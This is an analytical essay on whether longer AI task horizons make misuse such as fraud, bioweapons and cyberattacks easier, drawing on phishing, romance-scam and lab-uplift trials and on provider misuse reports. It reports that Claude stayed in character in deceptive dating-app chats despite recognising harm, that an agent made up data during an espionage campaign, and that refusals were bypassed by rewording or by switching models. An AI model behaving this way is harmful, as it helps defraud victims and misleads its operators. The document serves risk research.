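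Sometimes the person doesn't have to check the AI system's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks with quick and easy checks, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The system can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes, so a mistake along the way rarely makes it fail. The researcher spent one or two hours writing guidance for each of two large software projects, and the system then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code quality was low, and the researcher sometimes had to nudge the system to keep going.

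A novice may not need to be good at checking the AI system's work if tests quickly catch most mistakes. Slow or ambiguous feedback makes the work harder for both the person and the system. The amount of skill an attacker needs therefore depends partly on how quickly mistakes show.

### Where the formula goes wrong

In the bookshop example, the programmer can find the faults in each hour-long step by checking that step alone. Suppose instead that faults show up only when the programmer puts five steps together, and that the system then has to redo all five. If checking five steps takes five times as long as checking one, the programmer's total rises from 48 hours to 94. If faults show up only after ten steps, it rises to 254 hours, far more than writing the program by hand would take. A programmer who could tell which step had failed would avoid most of the extra work, but a novice probably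 couldn't tell.

Other steps can't be retried. For example, the bookshops might overwrite their old stock records without keeping a copy. If five of the 160 steps are like this, and nobody can inspect the result before it takes effect, the chance that all five succeed is 33%, however careful the programmer is with the rest. Attackers have the same problem when a failed attempt warns the victim or uses up something they can't replace.

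Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts who rated GPT-5's failures judged that about 3% would have been catastrophic if someone had used the result. A novice who accepted everything in the 160-step project would act on about 32 faulty results, and at that rate could expect about one of them to be catastrophic.

The assumption that retries are independent is also wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In an extreme version of the bookshop project, the system would always succeed at 128 of the steps and never at the other 32. A programmer who gave up on a step after one failure would need about 74 hours, including 32 hours of writing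 code by hand, which is still less than half of 160 hours.

An attacker who can't do the 32 steps by hand would be stuck unless they could divide those steps further or find another route. Even if each step has only an independent 1% chance of being beyond both the system and the attacker, a 160-step project has an 80% chance of containing at least one such step.

Clustered failures also make it hard to tell how an agent's failure rate changes during a long task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 63% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, though it doesn't change on any single task.

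Zhao proves that a horizon curve can't distinguish this kind of mixture from agents that really become less likely to fail as they go. Ord's revised curve may still describe how success falls with task length, but it doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable partway through a task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Using METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested a rising rate, which could mean that errors build up. But the results could also mean that the tasks' difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them, and they depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

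Short steps with a check after each help an attacker more if errors build up during a task than if failures come mainly from particular tasks the system can't do. In the second case, checking shows where the system is stuck but doesn't help the attacker solve the problem. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

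## The argument that longer horizons still make misuse worse

An attacker who splits a project into short tasks has to plan the steps, judge the results and spend time supervising. The longer an AI system can work alone, the less of this the attacker has to do, so longer horizons may help people who can't get far with short answers. The system could supply skill the attacker lacks or labour the attacker can't pay for. It could also replace accomplices, who can refuse or go to the police, and leave defenders less time to respond.

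Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They defined agents as AI systems that pursue long-term goals in the world with little human intervention. When a person has to guide an AI system, their expertise limits the result, but this limit is weaker for an agent that works alone. They therefore expected capable agents to make severe harm much more accessible to untrained people. They also warned that agents might take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone noticed. Agents in 2024 sometimes failed at simple tasks, so these were forecasts.

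Since then, researchers have tested AI systems that run scams from start to finish, and AI companies have published cases of real misuse. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the risk of fraud now comes more from sustained behaviour by agents than from single pieces of deceptive content. Fraud is a hard case for the argument because so much of it consists of short tasks. It is also a large part of misuse. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US government estimate that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

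### Which scams are long tasks?

A scam message takes minutes to write. Writing a million of them is a lot of work, but it is one short task repeated, like METR's thousand maths problems. By contrast, a romance scam, in which a fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money, looks like a long task. It lasts for weeks or months, although each reply takes about a minute.

The best evidence on messages and volume comes from a trial of phishing, deceptive email meant to get the recipient to click a link. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware used public information to personalise some of the emails.

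| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

People wrote much more convincing emails than the AI models did, but they needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. At that rate, a person would need about 160 hours to get the 330 clicks that the personalised AI emails got at about three cents a click. Small models like these would have short horizons on METR's tests, but that didn't matter because each email was a separate short task.

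An earlier trial found AI phishing emails as effective as those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. However, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system tailored each email to its recipient. The trial therefore doesn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches every target, a comparison Czybik and colleagues did make.

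The earlier trial had only about 25 people in each group, so the gain of two percentage points could easily be chance. The checks also took about a minute per email, even when nothing needed changing. At that rate, checking a million messages would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about 100 months of full-time work. A fraudster who wants to send that many has to leave most of them unchecked, so the AI system works unattended, but only for a moment at a time.

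In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could keep up a relationship for a week. Their 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI agent compared with 18% for the human, a difference of about six people. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI agent. The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the trial is weak evidence that AI is better than professional fraudsters at gaining compliance this way, but stronger evidence that AI can do so.

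The agent's conversation ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour. The agent could sustain a week-long relationship because written notes preserved the history from one day to the next, so the model only had to write the next reply.

A romance scam also takes less working time than its length in weeks suggests. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers in scam compounds keep dozens of conversations going at once. A worker who divides a 40-hour week among 30 victims spends 80 minutes a week on each, and a six-week romance takes 8 hours of work. The newest models have horizons of about 40 hours, although horizons measured on software tasks may not carry over to conversation. So a current system might be able to manage a six-week romance without the notes that an older system used to manage a shorter one.

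### Skill the attacker lacks

A scam operation takes much more work than any single message in it. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building their phishing tool took about 260 hours of skilled work, worth about $16,120. They calculated that a fraudster in a low-wage country would have to target 10,213 people to earn that back, under their middle assumption about how often a click leads to a payment.

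The expected profit per target doesn't depend on what the tool cost to build, so the number of targets needed to break even falls in proportion to the building cost. If an AI system did 90% of the building, about 1,000 targets would be enough. The true numbers are probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, but they would still fall in the same proportion. A longer horizon could make small frauds worthwhile even if the emails were no better.

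A skilled programmer could already build such a tool with help from an AI that can only handle short tasks. A longer horizon matters most to people who couldn't, and only if they lack the ability to organise the work and recognise mistakes, since short answers can supply anything else they lack.

A novice who can't check the results needs a system that gets nearly everything right. The cases published so far also involve many people who already knew a good deal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people who used its model Claude to develop weapons software already had access to the hardware and expertise with it.

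Scam compounds give another reason to doubt this argument. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, who said that senior specialists always handle the last stage of a romance scam, when the fraudster presses the victim for money. This stage requires improvisation, and a mistake can waste weeks of earlier work. It is also short, so a longer horizon wouldn't by itself make syndicates willing to hand it over to AI.

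But a novice fraudster may not need to judge the AI system's work, because they can see whether victims reply and whether money arrives. If each attempt costs little, the fraud can work even when most attempts fail. The skill channel is therefore strongest for crimes that allow many cheap attempts with visible results, and much weaker for a single project that takes months and gives no sign of failure until the end.

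### Labour the attacker can't pay for

Suppose an attacker knows exactly what to do and lacks only the staff. AI helps if the system and the time spent supervising it cost less than hiring workers.

Romance scams need a lot of staff. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust, almost entirely through scripted text. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said their operations used it daily, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting replies. None reported an operation that had automated the whole scam. The main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

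A case from April 2026 suggests that cost isn't always a barrier. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users and exchanged about 2.36 million messages. At a minute per message, that is two weeks of full-time work for about 490 people. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human and charged them for messages.

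These figures support the labour channel, but most of the work came in one-minute pieces. Cheaper models would have helped the studio more than longer-horizon models would. They would also be more useful to a compound for replacing 260 people who type scripted replies.

AI with a longer horizon could instead replace the people who run the operation. In the division that Gressel and colleagues studied, the remaining 13% of the staff managed the others, handled the final stage, maintained the technology and laundered the money. The studio used Claude for some similar work when it built the apps. Anthropic also found that people running influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, used Claude to write operating manuals, employment contracts and scoring systems for their own staff. The company says this work would otherwise need a staffed office. Each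 document is fairly short, but keeping them consistent as the operation changes is closer to what METR calls a long task.

Even free labour may achieve little if labour isn't the bottleneck, as influence operations show. Anthropic traced one network to a French advertising agency that sold political content to paying clients. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Hardly any real readers responded. Anthropic rated the network's reach two on a six-point scale, the same as an operation in Malaysia with about 1,000 fake accounts.

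By contrast, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic scored four. The operator used Claude to write scripts and news items for a local radio station that broadcast them every day, so the operation already had an audience. Across its cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. Anthropic stopped several of the other operations early, and some of them might otherwise have grown. Still, a longer horizon would mostly have helped the French network write more articles without gaining readers.

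### Accomplices who might refuse or inform

Hiring people costs an attacker money and adds risk. An accountant may ask questions, and an employee may leave and talk to a journalist. AI systems with longer horizons could reduce this risk by replacing those people, but only if some of them would have refused or informed and the AI systems would do neither.

Much of what researchers know about scam compounds comes from people who worked there. Of the 145 insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. If AI systems had written the messages, there would have been far fewer witnesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which now produces thousands of investigations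 a month with an AI assistant. The smaller unit has fewer people who could object.

AI systems may also be more obedient than the people they replace. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how human and machine agents responded to instructions to cheat. The machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

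However, an AI system can refuse to help with misuse, and the company that runs it can report the misuse to others. Claude refused to help the operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants to provoke action against them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operations it found and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing themselves, on principled grounds.

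A longer horizon may even make refusal more likely, because an attacker who hands over the whole project cannot hide its purpose by splitting it into parts. In the dating-app case, neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in any single conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that the content filters they tested caught none of their romance-scam dialogues, probably for the same reason.

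Refusals don't always stop an attacker, though. After Claude refused to name people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, in some cases after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character instead of refusing.

Attackers can also run a model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them or cut them off. One consultant used Claude for most of the engineering on a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with development but left the platform working. The accomplice channel therefore depends more on the longest horizon among systems that no provider monitors than on the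 longest horizon of any system.

Some accomplices are hard to replace however long an AI's task horizon is. The dating-app studio still paid real people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, and roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person. These workers could have informed on the studio.

### Time in which defenders could respond

Speed helps an attacker only if defenders would have stopped a slower attack and AI speeds up the attacker more than the defenders. Cyberattacks are the clearest example of speed helping, since Anthropic reports break-ins that took two to three hours from start to finish. Fraud is a more mixed example.

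A romance scam can't go much faster, because trust takes time to build. Gressel and colleagues had to make their agent wait before replying, since instant answers would have given it away. Speed can also expose an operation. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when sites in the French network published nearly identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of one another.

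Mass phishing benefits from speed, because an attacker wants to reach as many people as possible before a warning spreads. Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 personalised emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor. At the pace they wrote emails by hand, the same number would have taken about 480 hours. Fifty processors could have done the job in roughly an hour. But this speed comes from running many short tasks in parallel, which doesn't require longer horizons.

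Longer horizons can speed up an operation when each step depends on the one before, so that running more copies of the agent wouldn't help. Suppose such an operation has 20 steps and the attacker checks in once a day to approve the latest result and start the next piece of work. If the agent can do one step between visits, the operation takes 20 days. If it can do five, the operation takes four days, and defenders have 16 fewer days to notice it.

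Defenders can use AI too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* examines AI agents that pose as victims to gather information about scammers. It describes an arms race in which scammers use their own agents to tell these decoys from real victims, and defenders must keep improving the decoys.

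It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders would win such a race, but defenders are often slow to install what already works in a laboratory. The university's commercial filters flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to them. Banks, police forces and courts also have procedures that faster software won't necessarily shorten. However, AI companies can sometimes see an influence operation while its organisers are still planning it and writing the material, well before a social media company would. They lose this advantage if the attacker uses a local model.

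### What a longer horizon changes

Longer horizons have their strongest effect on who can attack. They reduce the money and labor needed to build and manage an operation, which brings in people with little money, few helpers or only part of the necessary skill. People who can't check the work benefit much later, unless they can tolerate frequent failures.

The number of targets an attacker can reach depends mainly on the price and quality of each short task, and on whether the attacker is willing to send messages unchecked. Longer horizons affect this number indirectly. They make operations cheaper, so smaller groups of victims become worth attacking, and they let one person run more operations at once. They speed up an operation most when each step depends on the one before and would otherwise wait for a person, and do little when the delay comes from the victim.

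A longer task horizon doesn't give an influence campaign an audience, open a bank account that will accept stolen money or make a victim trust a stranger sooner. It also doesn't determine how much damage a successful attack does. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions, and says that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Even in the most automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them.

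## Evidence from biology

Making a biological weapon would take a person months of physical work that a chatbot can't do. But a chatbot can answer a question within minutes, or look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next. Biology is therefore the clearest test of whether brief help is enough for misuse. It is also the setting of Karnofsky's scenario, in which an AI system takes the place of a remote expert adviser. Researchers can test that scenario safely by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks and letting only some of them use AI. Such trials measure what people manage to do, which time horizons measured on software can't predict.

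### What developers were testing in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A month later Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence behind decisions like this one in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the most common tests at eight AI companies were question sets that a computer could mark. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

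Models had outscored experts on most of these question sets. Expert virologists averaged 22% on the hardest one, on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. Ho and Berg argued that a low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, but that a high score was ambiguous. The questions didn't measure physical skill, and they barely covered whether an attacker could get access to a well-equipped laboratory.

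The companies' own trials with people were hard to interpret too. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that score, or 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the scale. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

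Ho and Berg called for trials in real laboratories, but warned that these could overstate what an attacker could do if they supplied the laboratory, or understate it if they were short. Researchers have since run two such trials with beginners. Both supplied the laboratory, so neither tested Ho and Berg's point about access to one.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, run at the research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, but only one could use AI. That group had the leading chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous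 biology. Before assigning the groups, the researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI.

In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model part of a dangerous project. Staff told them the goals but not the methods, and they had to pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, so the trial tested the effect of short answers on a month-long project.

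Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person gap is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, and it isn't evidence that AI lowered the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The estimate is imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

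The AI group mostly made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On one basic laboratory skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis after the fact because so few participants completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

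The other trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

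After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had succeeded. The paper reports three of five in the internet group, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Larger gains at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when novices did biology entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models from 2025 and compare their answers.

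Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Even at that accuracy, the novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

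AI didn't help novices on one long design problem, where those with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left the models with little to add. In the first section's example, better textbooks reduced the uplift in the same way.

The novices were also poor judges of the answers. When AI users said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. A novice who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask again, so the retries that splitting depends on don't happen. Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to several of them. On one problem set, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI averaged 25%.

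AI companies have run similar trials on written plans. In early 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts' plans scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The gains have since grown. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of them produced a fully workable plan. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that a difference of about one error may be noise.

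Anthropic has since concluded that its model Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious person capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. It also concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, couldn't replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. These conclusions are compatible because a model can help an attacker a great deal without replacing a specialist.

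A September review by MCNAIR criticised the evidence for the conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Most of that evidence comes from experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed chemical weapons. Because these are mainly failures of judgement, a longer horizon on software tasks wouldn't show whether a newer model had overcome them.

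In all of these trials, the model helped by answering questions in conversation, and its answers took minutes to produce. The participants planned the work, chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

| Trial | Who took part | Setting | Form of AI help | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | Chat answers | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |
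| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory, three days per attempt | Chat answers and research summaries | 3 of 5 finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer, up to 13 hours per task | Chat answers from several models | About 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |

### Why good answers didn't produce good experiments

One explanation for the gap between results on the computer and results in the lab is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. The trials give this explanation some support. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. While designing the Los Alamos pilot, researchers found that an earlier version of ChatGPT often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button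 on equipment that didn't have one.

But the basic skill that the Active Site researchers expected to depend heavily on personal teaching was easier than they thought, since 55% of the internet group mastered it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weak defence and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills.

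A reanalysis published in November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that bad advice was another cause. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the three core tasks. Participants had to make a design choice at the computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this stage as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one.

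According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people went to the bench with a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The other 31 had already made their mistake at the computer. The success rate among people with a workable design was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose workable designs may also have been more careful at the bench.

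I think this is the most important finding for the question of horizons. The novices were set back a great deal by a short question that 2025 models often got wrong, and a longer horizon wouldn't have fixed that unless the answers also improved. The answers have since improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and expect that new trials could find more uplift.

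Novices also have trouble asking AI useful questions. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical language and including the relevant details, while a beginner may not know which details matter. In the Active Site study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used pictures to diagnose problems. People who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyse. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

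This barrier may also be getting lower. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 handled badly written requests much better than models from 2025. If so, novices can now get better answers without learning to write better requests.

Trials are slow, which makes it hard to keep up with such changes. METR (2026) published Luca Righetti's lessons from the Active Site trial, which he co-authored. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between.

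Even a clear gain in lab skill wouldn't translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller increase makes sense if some would-be attackers lack other things they need, such as a laboratory.

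### Agents that take over the design work

The strongest objection to drawing conclusions from these trials is that they tested conversation, and AI systems can now do much more. An agent with a long horizon might plan a whole project from a stated goal, so a novice wouldn't need to know what to ask. It might also run long computational design work that no novice could direct one question at a time. The trials give this objection some support. Models working alone often beat novices who used them, and many novices at Active Site failed at a step that involved only a computer, which an agent with the right files might have done.

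*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that agents outperformed the median expert on several design and laboratory-automation tasks. These tasks are well-defined parts of such work, though, and doing them well is different from running a project in which laboratory results keep changing the plan.

Longer horizons could matter more directly for building specialised software. Some developers of biological AI tools, which can for example predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules, withhold technical details, partly to prevent misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute set out to test whether coding agents can recreate such tools from the limited information in a publication (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026), and it expects agents to get better at this. Rebuilding a tool is a long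 software project with many dependent steps, so it is much closer to METR's tasks than lab work is. If agents succeed, a person with little programming skill could obtain a tool that its developers had deliberately withheld, but would still have to use its output well and then do the physical work.

Robots could eventually take over some of the physical work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments from requests in ordinary language and coordinate the instruments. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill. But people built and configured this one, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals, and they didn't test what novices could do. An attacker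 would also need access to such a laboratory, and its operators might notice what the attacker was trying to make.

These results show that agents can do more of the computer work in biology than they could in 2025, but not how much further a person would get at the bench with an agent than with a good chatbot. A trial could measure that by giving one group an agent and another a chatbot. The result would be much more direct evidence on whether misuse requires long task horizons than any trial has produced so far.

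### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September report on misuse includes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. The company doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm, so the cases may not count as misuse. They still show how trained scientists use AI in research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous pathogen. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and writing. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical. This was step-by-step help, which would need only a short task horizon.

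Another scientist had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingency plans. Among the five, this was the clearest example of handing over a large piece of work at once. A model with a long enough horizon to write the whole application saves the scientist a lot of effort, but the experiments would still take as long as before.

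Two cases involved computational work on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. One of the researchers used Claude to build software that optimised the properties of such molecules. These two cases come closest to the long design work in the argument about agents. Anthropic's filter let most of the work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge the intentions of trained scientists working on new substances.

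In the remaining case, the filter blocked requests for help with a grant application about making a pathogen more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developers later had other companies' models answer requests that Claude refused. The task horizon of Anthropic's best model mattered less here than whether any capable model would answer.

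Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such work is. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Unlike the novices at Active Site, the scientists in these cases could ask precise questions, recognise many wrong answers and, in at least some cases, use a suitable laboratory. People like them are probably better able than novices to benefit from short answers, but the bench trials tested only novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the research before.

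## Evidence from cyberattacks

Novices in the biology trials had to do the physical work themselves, but most cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out steps as well as explain them. The work also resembles the software tasks on which METR measures time horizons. If long horizons help with any kind of misuse, they should help with cyberattacks. Several companies have published records of real attackers.

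Three questions are useful for every case: how long the AI worked between human decisions, what the person decided, and how skilled the person was. Long gaps between decisions suggest that the attacker relied on the AI to keep going alone. The decisions show what the attacker couldn't or didn't want to hand over. Skill matters because an expert can check results that a novice has to trust.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

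In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

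Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, the group's software sent several requests per second, faster than any person can type. That speed is good evidence that software was running the operation, but much weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

People chose the targets and then stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, allow Claude to use stolen logins, and decide what data to take and keep. Anthropic gives working times for two typical parts of the operation. The last column pairs the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other.

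| Part of the operation | Claude's work | Operator's work | Hours of AI work per operator hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 24 to 30 |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 18 to 24 |

An operator who spends 10 minutes on every four hours of Claude's work could run 24 such jobs at once, enough to cover most of the target list. But Anthropic also estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, which is only four to nine hours of AI work per human hour. The two examples may therefore come from the most automated parts of the campaign, or leave out time people spent on preparation.

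The operators also had to check Claude's claims. Anthropic found that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it reported stolen logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Each false claim adds a check to the supervision time in the earlier formula. But checking whether a login works takes only a moment, which may be why a few minutes of review were enough.

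Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted parts of this account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that others could look for on their own networks, so they had little to check. Some researchers wondered how the attackers got such reliable work from a model that frequently refuses requests or makes mistakes for everyone else. It also seemed odd for a state-backed group to run secret operations through an American company that could read its requests.

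These are good reasons not to rely on the 80 to 90% figure. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, partly because a company trying to make its product look powerful would have little reason to report that the product invented results. Later reports of similar operations, including some from Google, also make the general pattern more believable.

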